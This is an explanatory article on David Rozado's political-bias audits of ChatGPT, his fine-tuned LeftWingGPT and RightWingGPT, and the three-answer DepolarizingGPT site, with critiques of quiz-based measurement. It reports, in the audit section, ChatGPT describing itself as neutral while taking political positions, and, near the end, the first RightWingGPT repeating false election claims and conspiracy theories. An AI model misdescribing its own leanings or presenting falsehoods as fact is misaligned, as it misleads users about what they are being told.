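# David Rozado's LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT: a chatbot that gives three political answers

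## Where the project came from and what it set out to do

The data scientist David Rozado and the political philosopher Steve McIntosh built DepolarizingGPT, a free chatbot website, in 2023. It responds to each political question with one answer from the left, one from the right, and a third, the depolarizing answer, that is meant to combine values from both sides. McIntosh's *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot* lists suggested prompts ranging from whether Congress should have term limits to a rap battle between capitalism and socialism.

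Three language models, LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, write one reply each. The makers also call the whole website DepolarizingGPT, but below, the name refers only to the model. They sometimes call the depolarizing answer "integrating" or "integrative".

Rozado is an associate professor of computer science in New Zealand who studies bias in AI systems. McIntosh has a law degree and writes on politics and culture. He cofounded the Institute for Cultural Evolution, an American think tank, in 2013.

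The project depends on fine-tuning. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which is slow and very expensive. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller, chosen set of texts to change how it answers. Each text typically pairs a prompt with the reply the developer wants, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make such replies more likely. The grammar and general knowledge from the first stage carry over, so the second stage can be cheap.

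"Polarization" can refer to different things. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a policy question, such as how many immigrants a country should admit. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. One can exist without the other, as when neighbors agree about the minimum wage but still despise each other's party.

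### The ChatGPT audit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Rozado had already researched algorithmic bias and thought the field had paid little attention to political bias, so testing the new chatbot was "an obvious next step", he told Kearns in *Q+A* (2023), an interview for the news site Campus Reform. UnHerd, a British online magazine, dates his first post on the subject to December 5.

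Rozado used political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place people on one or more political scales. Most ask whether people agree or disagree with statements about topics such as taxes, policing, religion and foreign policy, then turn the answers into a position or a label. Some use only a left-right scale, while others, like the Political Compass, add a second axis from libertarian to authoritarian, so that a person can be both economically left-wing and hostile to state power.

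In January 2023 Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish. He typed each question into the chat window, often adding a request to choose one of the listed answers, and then entered ChatGPT's replies into the online version of the test, which scored them. He did this by hand because OpenAI did not yet offer the public a way to query ChatGPT automatically. On January 20 he put all the questions and replies online as *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests*.

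Fourteen of the 15 tests classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning, and the Nolan Test classed them as moderate. Rozado's *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, lists each result. The Political Compass put ChatGPT in its left-libertarian quadrant, the World's Smallest Political Quiz classed it as progressive, and the iSideWith quiz matched it most closely with the Democratic Party, the Green Party and two smaller parties. The January version of the chatbot would not answer some questions in the Pew Research Center's typology quiz, so for that quiz Rozado used answers that the version of December 15, 2022 had given him.

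ChatGPT's answers leaned left. They generally opposed the death penalty and favored abortion rights, a minimum wage, more immigration, stricter environmental rules and higher taxes on the wealthy. When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its political orientation, it usually replied that it had none and was giving neutral, factual information. This mismatch bothered him as much as the lean itself. He had no objection to a chatbot stating that vaccines do not cause autism, since evidence can settle that, but he objected to one that described itself as neutral while taking positions on abortion or the death penalty, which evidence alone cannot settle.

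Rozado also tested OpenAI's moderation system, a separate model that flags hateful text. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, then aimed the same sentences at different demographic groups. The system was more likely to flag the same insult when it was aimed at women rather than men, or at liberals rather than conservatives.

Rozado did not know where ChatGPT's political lean came from. In the brief, he suggests that it may have come from the training text, much of it from news media and universities whose staff lean left, from the people OpenAI employed to rate answers, from the instructions those people received, or from design decisions. He told Kearns that nobody outside OpenAI could know which, because the company had not disclosed how it built the model.

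Other studies support the audit's finding of a left-of-center lean. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a German team put 630 political statements to ChatGPT at about the same time and described its ideology as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian". Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, automated the procedure and ran 11 tests ten times each on 24 chat models from several companies, for a total of 2,640 runs. Most of the tests again placed most of the models left of center, and the Nolan Test was again the exception.

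The method is the weaker point, because people rarely give a chatbot a multiple-choice quiz and insist on an answer. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a critique of another team's paper with a similar finding, reports that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, declined to give an opinion on many of that paper's questions. In Rozado's 2024 runs, about a third of GPT-4's responses were unusable, mostly because the model disclaimed any political preference, and his software then asked again, up to ten times. When he repeated the experiment without the closing instruction to pick an answer, also changing two other settings, the chat models' scores barely changed. That addressed one source of pressure, but the format was still a quiz. By 2025 Rozado accepted the broader criticism, writing in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that forced choices do not accurately reflect how people typically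 use these systems. So the audit is good evidence that ChatGPT leaned left when someone pressed it for a position, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary user saw in early 2023.

### The first RightWingGPT

In February 2023 Rozado announced that he had fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's Davinci line, a close relative of ChatGPT, to give right-leaning answers. He called it RightWingGPT, "half-jokingly" by his own account.

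*RightWingGPT*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Rozado's description of the views he wanted the model to express. On social questions, the model was to favor the traditional family and Christian morality and oppose drug legalization. On economics, it was to favor low taxes, small government and free markets. It was also to support a larger defense budget and military intervention abroad, be reflexively patriotic, and accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

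Rozado gave RightWingGPT this particular kind of right-wing politics because he wanted a rough mirror image of ChatGPT on a two-axis political chart. The horizontal axis runs from left to right and the vertical axis from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top, with ChatGPT in the lower left. Rozado described folding the chart along the diagonal *y* = −*x*, which runs from the upper left corner to the lower right. The fold sends a point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, −*x*), so a model at (−4, −5), for example, would land on (5, 4), in the right-authoritarian corner. A free-market libertarian would have been just as far to the right economically but would not have been ChatGPT's reflection. The design therefore included a willingness to trade liberty for security, which many American conservatives would reject.

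The training material consisted of 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and a set of longer answers to open-ended political questions. Rozado puts the number of longer answers at 224 in the Manhattan Institute brief but at 489 in an earlier blog post, according to the passage quoted in *The Crazy Years*, a thread on the discussion forum Scanalyst. Neither account explains the difference. Rozado curated the answers by hand, drawing partly on conservative intellectuals such as the economists Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman, the journalist William F. Buckley and the philosopher Roger Scruton. In the post he also mentions views common among Republican voters.

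A few hundred examples is a small set even for fine-tuning, so Rozado had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, reword the material, which brought the total to 5,282 pairs of prompt and reply. Text written by a language model instead of a person is called synthetic data. The enlarged set was about six times the size of the original by the larger count of hand-curated answers (354 plus 489, or 843), and about nine times by the smaller count. Either way, more than four fifths of the training data was machine paraphrase. Paraphrasing varies the wording but adds few new opinions, so the political content still came from the few hundred answers that Rozado had selected.

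Computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300, excluding Rozado's own labor and what OpenAI had spent on the underlying model. That figure mattered most to his argument because it meant that almost anyone could do the same.

To check the result, Rozado gave RightWingGPT political orientation tests that he had not used in training. This guards against mistaking memorized answers to familiar questions for a general political lean. The new tests consistently showed a preference for right-of-center answers, and on the Political Compass the model landed on the opposite side from ChatGPT. The check is fair but not severe, because political quizzes cover many of the same issues, and training on answers from 11 of them probably covered most of the issues in a twelfth. Rozado also let a selected group of people talk to the model in a private demonstration, and all of them agreed that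 it leaned right, though he does not say in the brief how many there were.

RightWingGPT stayed private. Rozado said he could not afford to host it for the public and invited interested researchers to contact him for access. He built it as a warning rather than a product for conservatives, telling Kearns that the point was to illustrate "that politically aligned AI systems are dangerous". In the brief, he predicted that a chatbot with an obvious lean would attract users who enjoy having their views confirmed and drive others away. The others would move to a chatbot that suited them better, which somebody would supply because it costs so little to make. Each camp would then get its information from a chatbot that agreed with it, and polarization would grow. His experiment showed that the tuning was cheap and that it worked, but the steps about how users would behave were conjecture.

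Near the end of the brief, he suggested that AI systems should instead offer a range of legitimate viewpoints and balanced sources on contested moral questions, though he did not propose a design. He thought this might help people see past their blind spots and even play a part in "defusing societal polarization".

### The partnership with McIntosh

McIntosh's organization, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, had been working on American polarization for about a decade. Its *Articles and Op-Eds* lists a 2014 article, "Depolarizing the American Mind", in which he and Carter Phipps proposed a "synthesis platform" to get past the country's political stalemate. It also lists a series of invitation-only meetings on polarization from 2014 to 2016. After reading about RightWingGPT, McIntosh approached Rozado and suggested that they build a model to reduce polarization, as the two recount in *How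 artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, an op-ed for the news site The Fulcrum. The training text for the depolarizing answers later came from McIntosh's political philosophy.

They described the plan to Fox News in spring 2023. LeftWingGPT would be the counterpart to RightWingGPT, and a third model, DepolarizingGPT, would write the integrative answers. All three would run inside one system, so that nobody could see only their own side's answer to a question. McIntosh expected the site to go live in July.

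Rozado had made RightWingGPT to show what could go wrong, and now it was to be part of the remedy. The two uses are consistent if the danger comes from partisan chatbots that people consult alone or mistake for neutral, because the new system would label each answer and always show it beside the other two. In the brief, Rozado had called for AI systems to stay largely neutral on questions of value, and the partners had moved some way from that position. McIntosh held that bias "always exists" and that it was better to show people "a responsible right, a responsible left, and an integrated position".

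Rozado and McIntosh said they wanted the models to learn from "healthy" and "responsible" thinkers, not extremists, and Rozado said they had avoided "deranged viewpoints". He added that the process was automated, so he and McIntosh were not picking and choosing what the models learned. Automation can select the individual passages, but Rozado and McIntosh still had to decide which authors counted as responsible.

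The partners emphasized different effects they wanted the chatbot to have on its users. Rozado talked about exposure to other views: "People can expand beyond their own views and make up their own minds." Someone who does that might move closer to the other side on policy, which would reduce issue polarization, or might read all three answers and keep their positions. McIntosh focused on hostility, or affective polarization, and wanted to offer people something "beyond hating the other side". The op-ed, which McIntosh (2023) announced on his website that December, includes both aims. It hopes for a more nuanced understanding of differing political views and less of a tendency "to vilify the other side".

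## How the three models were trained, tested and released

Rozado explains how he built the three models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, the 2024 paper in which he also tested 24 chat models. He made each one by fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from the ChatGPT family, on a different set of texts through OpenAI's online service. The training made two passes over each set.

### Training data and cost

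Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on articles from left-leaning publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and on excerpts from books by the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others. He trained RightWingGPT on publications such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative* and on books by Thomas Sowell, Roger Scruton and others. He relied on political labels from AllSides, a company that rates the leanings of news outlets. In their op-ed, Rozado and McIntosh also name *The New Republic* on the left and *City Journal* on the right, and describe their use of this copyrighted material as fair use.

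The published texts for DepolarizingGPT came from McIntosh's Institute for Cultural Evolution and his book *Developmental Politics* (2020). The model therefore learned one organization's account of how left and right fit together, whereas the partisan models learned from many writers who often disagree with one another. Before the launch, Rozado had described different sources for DepolarizingGPT to WIRED, and he does not explain the change in the paper.

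All three training sets also included synthetic data. Rozado had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo write left-leaning answers to political questions for LeftWingGPT and right-leaning answers for RightWingGPT. For DepolarizingGPT, it wrote answers based on the principles of the institute and of McIntosh's book.

Rozado reports the size of each set in snippets (separate pieces of text) and in tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). Dividing tokens by snippets gives the average length of a snippet.

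| Model | Snippets | Tokens | Average tokens per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million | 221 |
| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million | 214 |
| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million | 1,196 |

DepolarizingGPT's training set had fewer than half as many snippets as either partisan model's but more tokens than both combined, because its average snippet was more than five times as long. Rozado does not explain the difference. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so the set's 17.1 million tokens equal nearly 13 million words, or more than a hundred average-length books. One book and the output of a small think tank could hardly supply that much text. Most of the set was probably synthetic, or else it repeated the same passages many times, as would happen if every example began with a long statement of the institute's principles.

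Rozado does not say what share of any model's training data was synthetic. He also does not say whether anyone checked the synthetic answers before training, or what prompts, if any, he paired with the articles and book excerpts. Other researchers could repeat his general method from the paper but could not rebuild the same models.

LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT were still cheap to train. Mowshowitz (2024) puts their total training cost at about $2,000, compared with less than $300 for the first RightWingGPT, in *How Chatbots became Political*, an essay for The New York Times. He gives no figure for DepolarizingGPT, but it probably cost more to train than the other two together, because OpenAI charges for fine-tuning by the token.

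### Test results

Rozado gave the three models the same 11 political orientation tests, with 401 questions in all, that he gave the other chatbots in the paper. His software put each question in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. It added an opening phrase and a closing phrase, picked at random from lists of 18 and 28, to push the model to choose one of the allowed answers. Rozado averaged the scores over repeated runs.

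Chatbots often reply with a sentence or two instead of a bare "agree", so Rozado used gpt-3.5-turbo again, this time to match each reply to one of the allowed answers. He rated 119 replies himself and agreed with gpt-3.5-turbo on 93% of them. Those replies came from the 24 other chat models, so the check does not directly cover the three he had fine-tuned.

RightWingGPT moved to the right and LeftWingGPT to the left, while DepolarizingGPT was on average closer to the center. The Political Compass has an economic and a social scale, both running from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean left on the economic scale and libertarian on the social scale. For comparison, the 24 chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale.

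Rozado shows the three models' positions on charts, without the significance tests he reports for the 24 models. The gap between LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT is still convincing, because it appeared on tests with different questions and different scoring. However, Rozado does not say whether he kept these tests out of the new models' training data, as he had done with the tests he used to check the first RightWingGPT.

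DepolarizingGPT's result is harder to interpret, because very different sets of answers can produce a score near the center. Suppose a test has ten statements, each scored from −2 for a firmly left-wing answer to +2 for a firmly right-wing one. A model that gives five answers worth −2 and five worth +2 scores zero, and so does a model that alternates between −1 and +1. Rozado confirmed with simulations that random answers also tend to average out near zero. He found that models without chat training landed near the center too, often because their replies were incoherent.

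Rozado thinks DepolarizingGPT scored near the center because it took fairly moderate positions on most topics, not because strong views on both sides canceled out. The paper doesn't break down the model's individual answers to support this.

Even if he is right, the makers wanted something more than moderation. In the op-ed, they say that the depolarizing answers should "transcend centrism" and avoid simply splitting the difference, though they admit that some fall short. A political orientation test cannot detect whether an answer does this. An answer on immigration that carefully combined border security with more work visas could get the same score as a vague one that avoided the issue. The score also does not show whether an answer describes both sides fairly. The tests involved no readers, so they provide no evidence about whether the answers make anyone less polarized.

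### The "spinning arrow" dispute

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, questioned whether such tests measure anything stable in a language model. They gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, which offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose one, three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and even the model that answered most often failed to give one about a quarter of the time.

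The researchers then read 100 of the unusable replies and found that 63 presented arguments for both sides. This is a particular problem for testing DepolarizingGPT, which Rozado and McIntosh built to draw on both sides. To give it a score, Rozado had to push it toward answers it was not designed to give on the website.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. When Röttger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position on the Political Compass moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift of about 3.0 units is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020.

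The models' answers also changed when the researchers asked them to write opinion pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in the opinion pieces. About two thirds of the changes on economic questions went from left to right, so GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing in the multiple-choice version than in its longer writing.

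They also doubted the quality of some of the quizzes. They pointed out that the Political Coordinates Test, which Rozado used, comes from IDRlabs, a website that also has a quiz on which Greek god you resemble. Four of the 11 tests in his 2024 paper come from that site.

Rozado agreed that future research should examine longer, open-ended answers, but he rejected the comparison to a spinning arrow because his results pointed in a similar direction across repeated runs, models and tests. He also found that a model's scores varied little between runs, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8.03%.

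That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Rozado's software picked a new phrasing for every question, so each run mixed many phrasings whose effects would largely cancel out. His averages could therefore be stable even if individual phrasings mattered a great deal. Röttger and colleagues instead used one phrasing for all 62 statements before switching to another. The coefficient is also a poor measure for a model like DepolarizingGPT on any scale centered on zero, because dividing by a mean close to zero gives a huge percentage even when the scores barely vary.

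The evidence is stronger for Rozado's claim about which way the models lean. Both models in the phrasing experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten phrasings. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a much larger test, with eight newer models, 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most of the models leaned left-libertarian on average, although phrasing, language and format strongly affected the scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the agreement between Rozado's tests as a reason to use the Political Compass, but limits its conclusions to how models answer that test.

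For LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, the direction of the lean matters, and a three-point shift would not move a strongly partisan model to the other side of the chart. The same shift could move DepolarizingGPT well away from the center, so the criticism is most damaging to the result the makers needed most.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that fine-tuning could change a model's score significantly, but that political texts did not shift scores differently from neutral ones. A general effect of fine-tuning cannot easily explain why LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT moved in opposite directions, though it might explain part of the difference between DepolarizingGPT and the usual left-leaning chatbots. Rozado could have checked this by fine-tuning a fourth model on nonpolitical text.

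### The 2025 measurements

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, published in January 2025, Rozado added three measures based on longer pieces of writing. He applied them to 20 ordinary chat models, six models without chat training, and LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. He left out DepolarizingGPT and gave no reason.

Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, including senators, judges and journalists. The total was 5,160 texts per model.

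Rozado first examined vocabulary. He collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used disproportionately in speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans favored, such as "balanced budget" and "illegal immigrants". He then compared how often each model and each party used them. He measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of relative frequencies match and grows as they differ more. The score is JSD(*M*, *D*) − JSD(*M*, *R*), where *M*, *D* and *R* are the relative frequencies for the model, the Democrats and the Republicans. A negative score means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'.

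He checked the method by applying it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated strongly with AllSides' ratings of the outlets (*r* = 0.80), so the phrases seem to indicate political leaning, at least in journalism.

LeftWingGPT clearly favored Democratic phrases, but RightWingGPT favored Republican ones only slightly. Rozado suggests that LeftWingGPT may be more partisan, or that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English. The starting model may also have mattered. All the ordinary chat models in the study, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote more like Democrats than Republicans, so a right-wing model built from one of them would have had to change more. A model can also take conservative positions without using much of Republican politicians' vocabulary.

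For the next two measures, Rozado had another OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the texts about public figures as positive, neutral or negative. He also gave the models three political orientation tests. On all of these, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT mostly matched their intended politics. He then put the four results on a common scale and averaged them. The two models' averages were closer to the extremes than those of any other model.

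This is better evidence than the quizzes alone, because visitors to the website read prose, not multiple-choice answers. The study does not report whether DepolarizingGPT borrowed language from both parties or wrote more warmly about one side's politicians, though Rozado could have used the same methods to check.

### Release and later changes

The chatbot did not launch in July 2023, the date McIntosh had given Fox News. McIntosh announced it on his website that December, the same month as the op-ed, so it was public by the end of the year. Rozado ran the tests for his paper between December 2023 and January 2024.

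McIntosh later reported in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT* that the depolarizing answer now came from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. His notice is undated, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and McIntosh describes it as the newest model, so the change probably happened between that release and early 2025. He does not say whether Rozado fine-tuned GPT-4o on the institute's material or whether the website just gives it written instructions.

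The test results in Rozado's 2024 paper are for a model that no longer writes the depolarizing answer. McIntosh mentions no change to the left and right answers, which presumably still came from the fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. If so, the upgrade to GPT-4o also made the comparison less even, because GPT-4o is a considerably stronger model and a visitor might prefer the depolarizing answer for its writing rather than its politics.

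Gurteen (2025) recommended the chatbot on his blog in May 2025 as "a fascinating new AI tool", and the Institute for Cultural Evolution's *Programs and Partnerships* lists it among the institute's projects. Neither source names the models behind it or proves that the site still works in December 2026. The chatbot depends partly on OpenAI, which hosts the models and can retire old ones, so the left and right answers may now come from different models or have stopped working.

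## The case for three answers and the objections to it

The argument for showing three answers, whichever models write them, begins with the claim that a chatbot's political bias "always exists". Any choice of training texts or human raters can tilt its answers. Rozado and McIntosh conclude in their op-ed that developers should declare the bias instead of denying it. Readers who know that an answer comes from the right can make allowances for that, which they would have no reason to do if they took it for a neutral summary.

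The website shows the left and right answers together because, with labels alone, people could still read only their own side. The makers also wanted "responsible" versions of both views, since it is easier to despise opponents after hearing only their worst spokesmen. McIntosh told Fox News that "most people want to fix what's wrong and preserve what's right", and that the left and the right need each other.

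Two well-argued answers can still leave the impression that one side has to lose. The makers added the depolarizing answer to show that both sides can gain. They write that, at its best, it reaches a "higher ground" beyond the usual political spectrum. They concede that some answers "inevitably fall short", but give no examples of good or bad ones and don't estimate how common each is.

### McIntosh's philosophy

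The idea of a higher ground comes from McIntosh's theory of why Americans are so divided, which he presents in *Why Centrism Fails and How to Overcome Hyperpolarization* (2020). He describes three worldviews. Traditionalists value faith, family, patriotism and sacrifice for the common good. Modernists, whose worldview goes back to the Enlightenment, value science, prosperity, merit and individual liberty. Progressives, whose worldview took shape in the 1960s, prioritize social justice, the environment and solidarity with oppressed people around the world.

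McIntosh argues that from 1945 until about 1968, most Americans were modernists who took their morals from traditionalism, and that the parties could therefore compromise for the good of the country. Progressives then questioned both those morals and patriotism itself. Centrists still appeal to loyalty to the country, but he thinks this no longer motivates enough people, and the middle they defend shifts whenever the left or right does. He therefore thinks polarization is a cultural problem that needs a cultural solution.

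McIntosh's solution is "values integration", in which people learn to see what is worth keeping in each worldview and its typical failings, then use the strengths of one to correct the failings of another. For example, patriotic loyalty can restrain the progressive urge to reject the whole system, and progressive concern for outsiders can restrain nativism. On immigration, he would combine the left's fairness and care with assimilation, to appeal to traditionalists, and a preference for immigrants with talent and resources, to appeal to fiscally conservative modernists.

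An integrator doesn't just split the difference between people's demands, but also considers the reasons behind them. Suppose one party wants a minimum wage of $10 and the other wants $16. A centrist might propose $13. An integrator would ask what each party is trying to protect. If one is concerned about jobs for unskilled workers, perhaps, and the other about a decent income, the integrator might propose a wage subsidy that serves both.

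McIntosh's main example of success is same-sex marriage. It gave traditionalists nothing they had asked for, but he credits its wide acceptance to its basis in family commitment, which they valued. The example is weaker than he suggests, because he picked it after it had succeeded, younger generations were more accepting anyway, and the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015 without any negotiated agreement.

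### Abortion as a test case

In February 2022, McIntosh's think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution (2022), applied the method to specific policies when it announced a "win-win-win" platform with proposals on homelessness, climate change, education, immigration and healthcare. It borrowed the approach from stakeholder theory, which advises companies to seek decisions that benefit customers, workers and investors together. According to the op-ed, the same method is "now programmed into" the chatbot, so the platform gives some idea of what the makers wanted from the depolarizing answer.

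The Institute for Cultural Evolution's *Abortion Rights* responds to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion that *Roe v. Wade* had established in 1973. It proposes a federal law that divides pregnancy into three periods.

| Period | Proposed rule | Who wins, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 weeks | A right to abortion in all 50 states | Progressives |
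| Next 12 weeks | Each state decides | Traditionalists, who keep states' rights, and modernists, who value federalism |
| Final 9 weeks | A viable fetus has a limited "right to be born", unless the mother's life or health is at risk | Traditionalists |

Modernists would also gain a bipartisan settlement that balances competing rights. During the first period, the law would protect access to abortion pills by mail and travel to another state.

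The proposal takes both sides' moral concerns seriously, but it is still a compromise. The institute calls it a "win-win-win compromise" in which each side roughly "gives a trimester to get a trimester", which is close to splitting the difference. The symmetry is misleading, because an opponent of abortion would probably count abortions rather than trimesters. By the institute's figures, only about 7% of American abortions take place at or after 15 weeks, so the first period would protect about 93% of them. The three periods also add up to only 36 weeks, about four short of a full-term pregnancy as doctors usually count it, so it is unclear when the final period would begin.

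Even a self-described fan of the institute rejected the plan. The blog post *A Response to Steve McIntosh's "A Proposed National Agreement on Abortion"* (2022) argues that none of the three groups could accept it as a win. Abortion opponents had just won in court and had no reason to bargain, while supporters of abortion rights already regarded *Roe* as the compromise. The blogger shares McIntosh's "integral" philosophy but preferred a law like *Roe* or, ideally, no restrictions at all, so people with that philosophy can still disagree about what an integrated policy looks like.

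The chatbot's answers may differ from the institute's paper. But the example suggests that when people disagree about basic rights, a depolarizing answer will often have to be either a compromise or one side's position.

### False claims from the first RightWingGPT

The makers' argument works best if the left and right answers differ in values but agree on facts. The first RightWingGPT, the private model from February 2023, got facts wrong when journalists tried it. In WIRED's trial, its answers included the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election, and they were evasive on climate change. The New York Times also tested it, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*. Its answers downplayed the consequences of climate change and repeated misinformation when reporters pressed it about right-wing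 conspiracy theories.

The election answer may have an innocent explanation. If the underlying model was trained mostly on text written before November 2020, the latest presidential election result in most of that text would be Trump's 2016 win. That would not explain the conspiracy theories.

Neither news organization tested the later RightWingGPT on the public website. Rozado and McIntosh might reply that they chose responsible sources for that model, but Rozado had already based the first one partly on respected conservative writers, who were probably not the source of the conspiracy theories. The theories more likely came from the enormous collection of text that the underlying model first learned from. Fine-tuning a model to write like a conservative may also make it more likely to repeat other claims common among conservatives online, and a left-wing model could pick up the left's errors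 in the same way.

Careful sourcing therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. Rozado's published tests of the later models measured their political lean, not their accuracy, so they cannot show how much the sourcing helped.

The side-by-side format offers some protection, because a reader who sees two answers contradict each other may check them. But it can also make a settled question look like a matter of opinion. Rozado himself distinguished between the two in the 2023 brief, using vaccines and autism as his example of a settled question. The website still gives a left-wing and a right-wing answer to questions about them, and even if both are correct, the labels suggest that the answer depends on one's politics. The makers could avoid this by giving a single sourced answer to factual questions, though many political questions mix facts and values.

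### Whose synthesis?

Another problem is that the website presents the depolarizing answer as a synthesis of everyone's worldviews, although the makers' own descriptions indicate that it comes from one think tank's. Apparently no published critic of the chatbot has raised this.

The Institute for Cultural Evolution describes its position as "neither left, nor right, nor centrist", but it has a definite view of history, in which modernism follows traditionalism, progressivism follows modernism, and a "post-progressive" outlook comes next. Its *Platform of Policy Recommendations* claims that its method "transcends progressivism because it does what progressivism cannot", namely recognize the worth of all three worldviews. In his 2020 article, McIntosh wants to help progressives by "maturing beyond their position of rejectionistic antithesis". Many progressives would hear that as an opponent's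 opinion of them. A religious conservative might also object to a theory in which traditionalism is the oldest stage and is losing its authority.

The institute also takes sides on policy. In its abortion paper, it favors keeping *Roe* and hopes that restrictive states will relax their laws as American culture "evolves". On climate change, McIntosh believes private companies can manage the move to clean energy more easily than the federal government. Both positions are defensible, but many Americans reject each of them.

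The makers describe the third answer in different ways. In the op-ed, it attempts to "transcend centrism", while in his 2024 paper Rozado says he designed the model to be "politically moderate". McIntosh, in *Why Centrism Fails and How We Can Better Achieve Political Cooperation*, argues for what he calls "integral centrism". These descriptions can be reconciled, but an answer from "higher ground" requires more trust than a moderate one, because it sounds like a verdict on the other two answers rather than another opinion on the same scale.

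In the makers' defense, the op-ed names the institute as the source, and the website never shows the depolarizing answer alone. But the labels are still uneven, because "left-wing" and "right-wing" describe an answer's politics, while "depolarizing" describes an effect the makers hope it will have. A label naming the institute would better follow the makers' own rule about declaring bias.

The format also simplifies the two sides. McIntosh's theory has four political positions, because he divides modernists into liberals, who emphasize fairness, and fiscal conservatives and libertarians, who emphasize liberty. The website gives one answer for the left and one for the right, so a single answer on drug laws has to represent both libertarians and religious conservatives.

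### Neutral and customizable assistants

Rozado's own policy recommendations favor a different design, a single assistant that states facts and takes no side on contested values. He called for this in the 2023 brief and again in a January 2025 report, more than a year after the chatbot's launch. In the 2025 report, he wants developers to keep AI systems "largely agnostic on most normative topics" and have them present the range of lawful opinion. He also wants developers to tell users about any remaining political lean, and he wants independent organizations to monitor it. He does not recommend the three-answer format in that report.

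The usual objection to a neutral assistant is that nobody can build one. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls true neutrality unattainable and cites Stanford researchers who argue that even moderate positions are political. Those researchers still think developers can approximate neutrality, for instance by presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labeling biased answers. The three-answer chatbot does a version of both, so its design is closer to a neutral assistant's than it first appears.

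A neutral assistant and a pair of partisan models differ in who makes each side's case. The neutral assistant reports what conservatives and progressives believe, and may do so without conviction or with a slant that readers do not notice. A partisan model argues like an advocate. It can make an unfamiliar view more persuasive, but advocates also leave out inconvenient facts.

In 2025, AI companies and the US government both favored neutrality, at least in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic developed their own tests for political bias. That year, Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Google's Gemini consistently refused to choose answers and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, but most of the others answered after a nudge or two. The mainstream chatbots that answered generally leaned left, although Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had moved right on one of the quizzes.

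That year the Trump administration also issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limited federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among ideological concepts, but many people on the left consider both established facts. The two sides therefore disagree about what a neutral answer would contain, which supports the makers' first premise.

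Rozado has also considered letting users choose an AI system's values. In February 2024, he criticized Google's Gemini for putting diversity ahead of historical accuracy in pictures of scientists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Portraits of 17th Century Physicists*, he suggested that users could "adjust the knobs themselves" instead of leaving the decision to a small elite. He acknowledged an obvious risk of "filter-bubbles on steroids", nearly the same phrase he had used about partisan chatbots to The New York Times a year earlier.

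The three-answer chatbot avoids that risk on its own site because users cannot turn off the opposing answer. They can still skip it, however, and read only the answer whose label they like. The larger problem is that people choose which chatbot to use. Those who want one that agrees with them, the group Rozado worried about, are unlikely to pick a site that always includes the opposing view.

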